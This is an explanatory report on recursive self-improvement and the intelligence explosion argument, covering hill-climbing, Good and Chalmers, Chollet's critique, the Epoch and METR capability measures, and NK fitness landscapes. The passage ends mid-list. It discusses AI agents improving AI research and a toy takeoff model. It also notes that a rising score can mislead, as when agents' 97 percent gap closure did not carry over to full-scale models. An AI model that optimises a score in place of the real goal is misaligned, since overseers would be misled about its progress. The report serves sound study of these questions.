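# Why raising machine intelligence is not simple hill-climbing, and what is known about how a system could become more intelligent

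## What hill-climbing is, and what the idea of self-improving machines assumes

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help make more capable AI systems. Writers on computing have discussed it since the 1950s, mostly because it might lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each machine helps build a better one and machine intelligence rises far above the human level in a short time.

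Arguments for an intelligence explosion tend to treat intelligence as a height that a machine climbs, with each step up making the next one easier. Hill-climbing, a search procedure in computer science, works in a similar way. Its strengths and weaknesses are a good guide to what these arguments assume.

### The algorithm

Hill-climbing is a way of looking for a good design when nobody knows in advance what the best one looks like. It needs a set of possible designs with a score for each (the search space) and a rule for what counts as a small change. The search then runs as follows:

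1. Start with any design and note its score.
2. Try the small changes available from there and score each result.
3. If the best result beats the current design, switch to it.
4. Go back to step 2.
5. When no small change raises the score, stop.

Suppose a machine has a single dial that runs from 1 to 9, and a small change means turning the dial by one notch. Here are the scores for two such machines.

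| Dial setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Machine B | 10 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 80 | 70 |

On machine A, a search that starts at setting 1 improves its score at every step until it reaches setting 7. It stops there because both neighbouring settings score 60, and setting 7's score of 70 is the best on the dial. On machine B, the same search scores 10, then 30, then 50, and stops at setting 3. Setting 8 scores 80, but to reach it the search would have to pass through scores of 40 and 20, and the rule doesn't allow a step down. Setting 3 is a local optimum, a design that no single small change improves, though better designs exist elsewhere.

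Whether a search gets trapped on machine B depends partly on where it starts and which moves it can make. A search that starts at setting 6 reaches 80. So does one that can move the dial as many as four notches at a time, since it can go straight from setting 3 to setting 7. How often real searches meet such traps depends on how rugged the search space is, and an AI system has many dials to set.

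### Weights, training, loss and benchmarks

Most of the AI systems in this debate are large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from a huge body of text, typically by predicting what comes next. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine its output. Training sets these weights. The computer runs the model on some text and calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process.

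Training closely resembles hill-climbing, except that it goes downhill, because a lower loss is better. The main difference is that training uses calculus to find a direction for changing all the weights at once, instead of trying changes one by one.

Researchers can't work out from a low loss which jobs a model can do, so they use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a way of marking the answers. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model the code of a real software project and a real bug report, and the model's fix has to pass the project's tests. Once models score close to 100 percent, a benchmark is "saturated" and can no longer measure improvement.

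A second, slower search surrounds the training of any one model. People choose the data, the layout of the network, the training procedure and the code that runs it all, then train a model and see whether it is better. Self-improvement is mostly a question about this outer search, and AI systems already do parts of it. Anthropic's article *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) describes a test that the company gives each new version of its model Claude. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The process is nearly textbook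 hill-climbing, except that a step can be a whole rewrite rather than a small change. The score is the running time, which people chose beforehand.

### Good's argument

The classic case for an explosion comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good had raised the idea in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), and gave it its famous form six years later. As Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put it, an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

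1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far outdoes every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of such feedback, points out that Good left step 4, the repetition, implicit. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled it out in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that the first machine is a better designer than the humans who built it, so it can design a better machine than any that humans can design, including itself. Its successor is a better designer still, so the same reasoning applies again, and the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

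But intelligence can keep rising from one machine to the next without rising very far in total. Chalmers gives the case of a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, whose successor gains only 5 percent, and the next only 2.5 percent. If the gains go on halving forever, every machine can still design a better one, as the argument requires, yet the total gain never gets much past 21 percent. If every generation instead gained 10 percent, the forty-ninth would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first maker. The premise that each machine can design a better one holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine how large the total gain will be.

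Whether an intelligence explosion would follow depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made much the same point using nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, each neutron leads on average to *k* new neutrons. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the first pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked what the corresponding number is for intelligence put back into making more intelligence, and did not claim to know. Economists now write the same question as a growth equation, and they see the same gap in Good's reasoning. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*,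 Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) observe that an explosion "may not follow" if ideas become harder to find or if some part of the feedback loop becomes a bottleneck.

### Five assumptions

Good's argument and the dial can now go side by side. For a machine to climb to ever greater intelligence one step after another, each step making the next easier, five things have to hold:

1. There is one quantity to raise.
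2. Small steps lead upward from wherever the climber stands.
3. The climber can tell whether a step helped.
4. Steps do not become too expensive.
5. A higher position makes the climber better at climbing.

The dial has a single score because the example stipulates one. Whether intelligence has anything similar is disputed. Good's claim, as the philosopher David Thorstad reads it, makes most sense if there is an unambiguous thing called general intelligence that machines can have more or less of. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* grants this for the sake of argument, but many critics do not. Chalmers avoids the problem by allowing any capacity, so long as having more of it makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with that same capacity. Programming ability might qualify. This keeps the argument logically intact, but an explosion in programming ability matters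 only as much as whatever rises along with it, which has to be established separately.

Small steps could leave a system trapped, as on machine B. Chalmers thinks this is less likely in practice, because the space of possible minds has an enormous number of dimensions and so a great many ways out of any one spot. Designers can also leap to a promising region some distance away, but this requires someone to be good at predicting the scores of designs nobody has tried.

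It can be hard to tell whether a step helped. Researchers call whatever judges an output or a change a verifier. A stopwatch is an excellent verifier, but most of what people want from a more intelligent machine has nothing so reliable. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude-powered agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and roughly $18,000 of computing. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Hill-climbing on the score alone would have treated nearly all of the 97 percent as progress, even though the result did not carry over cleanly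 to full-scale models.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Thorstad expects artificial researchers to face the same decline, because better researchers don't replenish the supply of easy discoveries. However, this growing difficulty stops progress only if the work required outgrows the capacity to do it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a paper on how efficiently systems improve, notes that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, if more contributors work in parallel and share results so that they don't repeat one another's efforts.

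Self-improvement differs from ordinary hill-climbing in assuming that a more intelligent system is better at finding further improvements. In the dial example, the search is no better at setting 7 than it was at setting 1. Chalmers defends the assumption with the example of Turing, arguing that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines, and that the example comes from the very start of the field, when easy discoveries remained. Thorstad is right about the example, because one early case cannot support a rule about a long chain of machines. But Chalmers only needs the relation to hold for one kind of system over perhaps a hundred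 generations.

Anthropic's speed test also offers partial evidence on this. Later models are far better at hill-climbing, but people trained those models, and the test does not measure how much the earlier models' work contributed to the later ones.

These assumptions can fail one at a time. A chess program has a single clear quantity to raise, its rating, and game results show whether a change helped, but a program that plays better chess is no better at writing chess programs. Drug research can have good trials and still face rising costs. The consequences depend on which assumption fails. If a more intelligent system is no better at raising machine intelligence, improvement can continue at whatever pace people manage, but it doesn't feed on itself. If each improvement takes far more resources than the last, progress slows unless money, computers and researchers grow to match. A misleading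 score is worse in one respect, because it keeps rising while the system gets no better.

None of this makes self-improvement impossible. Human science has progressed without a single score to maximise, even though some scientists have spent whole careers on dead ends and research has become more expensive. Thorstad thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely but physically possible, and argues that the reasons for doubt put the burden of proof on those who predict one.

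### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

Some disagreements about recursive self-improvement are about what the phrase means. Yudkowsky popularised it in the 2000s, and Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes an early use of it for an AI designed to understand and modify itself. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, report that some people now use it more broadly, for any feedback in which models' capabilities affect how models improve. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for improvement without human involvement.

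The meaning can shift within a single news story. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the phrase to AI that helps speed up AI research, and in the same piece reported Clark's estimate of a better than 60 percent chance that a model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. A month later, Favaro and Clark reserved the phrase for the fully autonomous version and wrote, "We are not there yet". Under the definition in *From Grind to Grasp*, which does not require autonomy, each system must help produce a successor that can improve further with less work, or improve more with the same resources, and such gains must continue along a sequence of systems.

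*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines recursive self-improvement broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off. By that definition, it was under way by 2022 at the latest, when researchers used an AI system to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation central to running neural networks. This report uses the broad definition from here on because it leaves open how much of the work AI does and how far the process goes.

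Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase in their models and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress in AI that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee it, because progress could still slow down if each new idea were enough harder to find than the last.

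## Whether intelligence is one quantity that can be measured

In 2017 François Chollet, the AI researcher who created Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, published an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. It denied that machines have any single thing called intelligence to raise. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage the same year in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

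### Chollet and Yudkowsky

Chollet held that intelligence exists only relative to a situation. Human intelligence is suited to being human, and a newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Much of what people can do also depends on things outside the brain, such as language, books and tools. Chollet therefore compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguish intelligence, which belongs to an individual, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology.

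Chollet also argued that AI that helps to build AI would run into bottlenecks, as science does. Science already improves itself, because each generation of researchers works with the tools and results of the last. Yet exponentially growing effort has produced only linear progress. By Chollet's reckoning, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Chollet attributed this to the longer training and narrower specialisation that newcomers need as knowledge expands, and to the difficulty of coordinating the parts of a larger system.

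To show that no intelligence is general, Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem: averaged over every possible problem, no problem-solving method beats chance. Yudkowsky replied that this average includes vast numbers of problems with no pattern at all, whereas the real world is full of patterns, and used coin tosses to explain. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads from the M heads and N tails seen so far:

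chance of heads = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 probability that the next toss will be heads. A predictor that always answers 73 percent is exactly right for a coin with that bias, but Laplace's rule predicts almost as well within a couple of hundred tosses, and it also works for a coin with any other bias. A human can also notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule can't detect. None of them beats chance on a fair coin, but in a world with patterns, some methods work in more places than others.

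This is a sound answer to the theorem. It establishes a rough order, from narrower methods to more general ones, with no numbers attached.

Chollet also argued that people with exceptional IQs don't gain exceptional power over their circumstances. Yudkowsky replied that all humans have nearly the same brain, so the differences between them are a poor guide to what another design could do, just as nobody could have predicted from the cleverest chimpanzee that humans would reach the Moon.

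Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days by playing against itself. It became far better than any human without using the knowledge people had built up about the game. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between this and learning to do science. But Go has exact rules, is easy to practise, and gives a clear result at the end of every game, and most research has none of these features. AlphaGo Zero also did not redesign its own learning method, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. So the example shows only that human knowledge does not limit what a program can achieve where practice is easy and results are clear, a narrower conclusion than Yudkowsky wanted.

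Chollet's 2017 essay is out of date in one respect. It described AI systems as specialised in extremely narrow tasks, such as playing Go or sorting images. That was accurate then, but a single language model now writes software and solves mathematical problems.

Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet that recent science has not accelerated, which he blamed on badly run institutions, but he pointed out that world economic output has grown exponentially. He also imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, with computers to work on but no new laboratory experiments. Their progress might be only 50 times faster. The 50 is a guess, but a bottleneck can clearly shrink a gain without cancelling it. Chollet showed that bottlenecks exist, but not how much they limit AI research. The two also measured progress differently. Yudkowsky's measure, economic output, is in dollars, while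 Chollet's "about as much physics" has no unit.

### Intelligence as efficiency at learning

Chollet later defined intelligence, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), as how efficiently a system acquires skills, meaning how much skill it gains across a range of tasks relative to its experience and built-in knowledge. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, paraphrases this as capability per unit of input. The inputs might include training data, built-in knowledge and compute (the number of calculations used).

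A capability score measures how well a system performs on a stated range of tasks, regardless of how it got there. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games to reach its level, far more than any professional plays in a lifetime. The program is easily the more capable player, but the professional may well be more intelligent by Chollet's definition, which takes that difference in experience into account.

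So a company can raise a model's capability by spending more on training without making it more intelligent in Chollet's sense. This may not matter much for self-improvement at first, because an inefficient learner can still master any job that its developers can give it enough practice in. Learning efficiently matters more in frontier research, where a new problem comes with few examples to learn from.

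### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In practice, researchers mostly measure capability. The difficulty is that developers test different models on different benchmarks, and old benchmarks saturate, so raw scores from 2023 and 2026 are hard to compare. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, deals with this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, which resembles a technique that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has one number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope α. They combine as follows:

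expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50 percent. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles Chollet designed to test how well a system learns new skills, has a slope of 0.21.

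| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A computer estimates these numbers by finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once, and it gives a range of plausible values for each. The fit includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent.

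Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Under the equation, each extra point multiplies the ratio of marks gained to marks lost by a fixed factor on a given benchmark, about 1.23 on ARC-AGI and 1.08 on WeirdML.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month. The record is 24 points above GPT-5's score. Epoch estimated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. For a model with a score of 174, the equation predicts more than 99 percent on ARC-AGI and about 91 percent on WeirdML, so neither test separates the best models very well. Epoch therefore has to keep adding harder tests. Old scores can also change when Epoch refits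 the equation. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 169 by November.

The index has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular tests, which makes some models look more capable than they are, and that a highly specialised model may score poorly even if it is excellent in its own field.

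### METR's time horizon

METR measures capability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time instead.
2. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools and a program that lets it act, attempts each task six times.
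3. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50 percent is the agent's time horizon.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time the tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task, because its success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, who are slower than someone who already knows the project.

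The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent when the analysis accounted for people who had tried a task and failed. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time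 also depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

### Ranking systems and putting numbers on them

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, the ranking would not show whether the gap between the first and second was bigger than the gap between the second and third. Ord illustrates this with chess. Under the usual formula for Elo ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises by the same amount each decade, while its odds of winning, ignoring draws, are multiplied by ten.

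| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 20 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The rating has risen in a straight line and the odds exponentially, while the chance of winning has barely changed since year 10. All three columns describe the same games and rank the program's versions in the same order. Someone could use them to argue that chess programs are improving steadily, explosively or hardly at all, depending on which column they chose.

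The two main measures of AI progress, Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon, differ in the same way. When Epoch launched its index, it found that a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. A rise of 14 points a year would then mean a doubling about every four months, close to METR's latest figure. Linear growth on Epoch's scale is therefore exponential growth on METR's, and neither is the true shape of progress.

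Chalmers illustrates the argument for an intelligence explosion with a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, which requires a scale on which 10 percent means something. On Epoch's index, a score of 165 is 10 percent higher than 150. Had Epoch placed its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the same two scores would be 65 and 50, a difference of 30 percent. Time horizons have a natural zero, but multiplying task length by the same factor need not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. The estimated difficulty hardly changes between two minutes and 30, and then climbs. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although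 both are tenfold gains.

A measure can even become infinite without anything dramatic happening. Ord gives the example of the average time a system runs before making a mistake, which becomes infinite when its accuracy reaches 100 percent. Likewise, a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks in METR's suite, but it might still be poor at learning from few examples or coming up with original ideas.

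### Where capabilities stay uneven

One number can predict many benchmark scores only if the scores tend to rise together. They largely do, at least in the subjects that Epoch scores separately. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. At 14 points a year, the six-point gap is about five months of progress. But models can rank differently in different subjects. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, while trailing it overall.

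Scores can also rise together without measuring the same ability. Shoe size and vocabulary rise together in children because both increase with age. Newer models have more compute and better training than older ones, so nearly all their scores are higher, and they would be even if mathematics and programming had nothing in common. *METR Time Horizons* observes that progress on both METR's measure and Epoch's became about twice as fast in 2024. This agreement makes the trend more credible, but it doesn't show that one underlying ability produced it.

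*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argues on philosophical grounds that reducing this ability to one number would be arbitrary. On this view, failing at a task that looks easy to people would not by itself show that a very capable system lacked general intelligence. An excellent IQ test result would be equally weak evidence of broad ability.

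The largest gaps are between work that a computer can mark and work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in its November tests, and its staff judged none of these evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is much easier in coding and mathematics than in choosing a research direction.

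Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe testing AI on 11 of Epoch's own office tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and conclude that AI can't yet automate Epoch. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of the top two models on Epoch's index met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

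In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used models' ECI scores to estimate the length of task they should complete 80 percent of the time, and compared the estimates with figures for research work inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The ratios are partly due to differences between the companies' tasks and METR's. But METR itself expects the length of task a model can complete to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, so researchers have to test a model on a particular job to know what it can do there.

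### What an improvement loop needs

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can accept all this and reply that the argument doesn't need a measure of intelligence in general. It is enough that AI systems get better at AI research and help produce systems that are better at it still, whatever their other abilities. Chalmers's version of the argument already allows for this.

Ability at AI research is also easier to measure than intelligence. One measure is how much sooner a laboratory gets the same result with AI than without it, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to judge this acceleration at one company. Several recent economic models are narrower still and track only computational efficiency. If a new method halves the calculations an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so these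 models don't need a measure of intelligence. Ord points out that they describe an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. They may understate what would happen, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

The reply succeeds against Chollet's claim that there is no general intelligence to raise, but unevenness remains a problem because AI research requires several skills. Researchers write code, run experiments, interpret confusing results and decide what to try next, and a system may improve quickly at some of these and slowly at others. A system better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at improving each of these skills, but this doesn't explain how a less even system would reach that level. A million copies of a model that writes superb code but has poor judgement about experiments would run many uninformative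 ones. How far the loop can continue with narrow abilities depends on whether more of one skill can make up for too little of another, and METR's tests suggest that judgement is the scarce skill.

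## Local optima and detours in the search for better designs

Judgement matters in research partly because the path to a much better design can look bad at first. On machine B, where the best score is at dial setting 8, a search that accepts only improvements stops at setting 3. How often real searches get stuck this way depends largely on how much the parts of a design affect one another.

### Kauffman's NK model

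In the late 1980s the biologist Stuart Kauffman and colleagues proposed a model of this for genes, known as the NK model. It works for any design made of parts:

1. A design has N parts, each set to 0 or 1, so there are 2^N possible designs.
2. Each part contributes to the score. Its contribution depends on its own setting and on the settings of K other parts.
3. For every combination of those K + 1 settings, the model draws a random number as the contribution.
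4. The design's score is the average of its N contributions.
5. A small change means flipping one part.

If K is 0, no part affects any other. Hill-climbing can set each part to whichever value contributes more, and it always reaches the best design. Once K is above 0, flipping one part also changes the contributions of the parts that depend on it, and traps can appear. Suppose a company is choosing the size of a neural network and the step size for training it, with these scores:

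| | Old step size | New step size |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 60 | 50 |
| Large network | 40 | 90 |

The company starts with the small network and the old step size, which score 60. Changing only the network lowers the score to 40, and changing only the step size lowers it to 50, so hill-climbing stops. Making both changes at once would raise the score to 90.

At the extreme, K is N − 1 and every part affects every other. Flipping one part then replaces all the contributions with new random numbers, so knowing a design's score is no help in guessing its neighbours' scores. *Evolutionary accessibility of modular fitness landscapes* (2013) gives a short derivation of the number of local optima in this case:

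1. A design has N neighbours, one for each part that could flip.
2. It is a local optimum if it has the highest score among these N + 1 designs.
3. The scores are all random, so each of the N + 1 designs is equally likely to have the highest. The chance is 1/(N + 1).
4. There are 2^N designs, so the expected number of local optima is 2^N/(N + 1).

For N = 10 this comes to 1,024/11, or about 93 local optima, only one of which is the best design.

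A search also gets stuck quickly here. Its first move takes it to the best of 11 designs. That design has nine neighbours the search hasn't scored, and the chance that all nine are worse is 11/20, or 55 percent. With 1,000 parts instead of ten, the chance is still 50 percent. So Chalmers's point that a space with many dimensions has many ways out fails if neighbouring designs have unrelated scores.

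Most real designs fall between the extremes. In *Local Optima Networks*, Ochoa, Verel and colleagues (2014) scored all 262,144 designs for N = 18 in 30 random landscapes for each value of K, and counted the local optima.

| K | Average number of local optima |
|---|---|
| 2 | 43 |
| 4 | 221 |
| 8 | 1,669 |
| 12 | 5,270 |
| 17 | 13,801 |

The formula predicts 13,797 for the last row. *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* (2026) derives the same trend for a wider class of landscapes, where the number of local optima increases with the strength of the interactions.

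Designers can reduce the number of local optima by building a system from modules. If the 18 parts form six groups of three, and each part interacts with both others in its group but with none outside it, each group has on average 8/4 = 2 local optima. The whole system then has on average 2^6 = 64, compared with almost 14,000 when all the parts interact.

Some local optima are also much better than others. In Ochoa and colleagues' landscapes, higher peaks tended to have larger basins, meaning that hill-climbing reached them from more starting designs. A search that restarts many times from random designs should therefore find good peaks more often than poor ones. But the basin of the highest peak shrank roughly exponentially as K rose. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (Chen and Tang, 2025) describes a laboratory evolution experiment in which only 74 of 514 local optima had high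 fitness.

Chen and Tang also prove that when K grows in proportion to N, there are exponentially many designs close to the best that differ from one another in about half their parts. If two of these designs are close enough to the maximum, any series of small changes from one to the other lowers the score along the way. A team with an excellent design might have to accept a worse one for some time to reach a different excellent design.

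### Searching for novelty

These traps arise even when the score measures exactly what people want. A score that only roughly tracks the goal can create more of them. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when the fingers are pulled apart and loosens when they are pushed together. Someone who scored each move by the distance between the fingers would never push them together, and so would stay trapped.

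Lehman and Stanley tested the idea with simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors that detected nearby walls and the direction of the goal. An evolutionary program made random changes to the networks and bred from the highest scorers. It began with very simple networks and gradually added connections. The experiment compared three ways of scoring a robot:

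- **Goal:** how close to the goal it finished, in a straight line.
- **Novelty:** how far it finished from the nearest places where other robots, past and present, had finished.
- **Random:** a number unrelated to what it did.

Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal, and in the hard maze a robot had to move far away from the goal before it could reach it. Each run allowed up to 250,000 trials.

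| Runs that reached the goal | Goal score | Novelty score | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, the search took about three times as many trials with the goal score as with the novelty score. In the hard maze, the goal score worked no better than a random score, because the robots gathered in the dead end nearest the goal and any step towards the real route lowered their scores. Under the novelty score, the score for finishing in a dead end fell as more robots finished there, so the search moved on.

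Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, which let robots finish somewhere new simply by wandering into the empty space outside. Only 5 of 100 runs succeeded with the novelty score, and 2 of 100 with the goal score. Novelty had worked so well in the closed maze partly because the walls limited where robots could finish.

The straight-line score was also easy to beat. Measuring distance along the corridors would have led the robots to the goal, but that requires a map of the maze, and researchers looking for an unknown design have no such map. Lehman and Stanley generalise from the maze results in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), proposing that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". Novelty search also did better with a walking robot, but results from two mazes and one robot can't establish what is true of most objectives.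 They do give a reason to keep designs that score badly but do something new, and some self-modifying programs keep an archive of past versions partly for that purpose.

### A search that looks further as it improves

Neither of these methods gets better at searching as it goes along. A blogger called niplav simulated one that does, in *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*. Each point on a grid represents a possible program, and the point's value is that program's intelligence. At every step:

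1. The program's resources grow by 0.1 percent, which raises its effective intelligence by the same proportion.
2. The program moves to the best adjacent point, if that is an improvement.
3. It then checks every point in the surrounding region and moves to the best one. The more intelligent the program, the larger the region.

A program at a local optimum can eventually escape, because its growing resources slowly widen the region it can search until a better point falls inside it. Moving there makes the program more intelligent, which widens the region again. niplav ran the model once on each of 14 grids, for 2,048 steps, and nine of the runs had at least one sudden jump after the first step. One jump multiplied intelligence by about 16, although resources grew less than eightfold over the whole run.

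The simulation is weak evidence that real AI would behave this way. It assumes that a more intelligent program can search a larger region, which is much of what needs proving, and niplav calls the region's growth rate "pretty much arbitrary". The grid's values came from an algorithm for drawing artificial mountains, whereas niplav thinks real programs would vary far more, with most of them worthless and a few extremely good. niplav later wrote in the comments that they no longer really endorsed the post. The model still shows that a long period without progress does not rule out a large jump at the end of it.

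### Why training rarely gets stuck

Neural networks provide the best evidence that traps may be less of a problem. Gradient descent, the downhill method that sets a network's weights, works well on networks with billions of weights. Researchers had long worried that training would stop at a poor local minimum, the downhill version of a local optimum.

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) offer an explanation in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*. If we picture the loss as the height of a landscape, a level point with only one weight is almost always the bottom of a valley or the top of a hill. With two weights, it can also be a saddle point, like a mountain pass, where the ground rises in one direction and falls in another. Gradient descent can leave a saddle point by going down the falling side. It can be trapped only where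 the ground rises in every direction.

If each direction had an independent, even chance of rising, the chance that all of them rise would be:

- 1 in 4 with two weights
- 1 in 1,024 with ten weights
- about 1 in 10^30 with 100 weights

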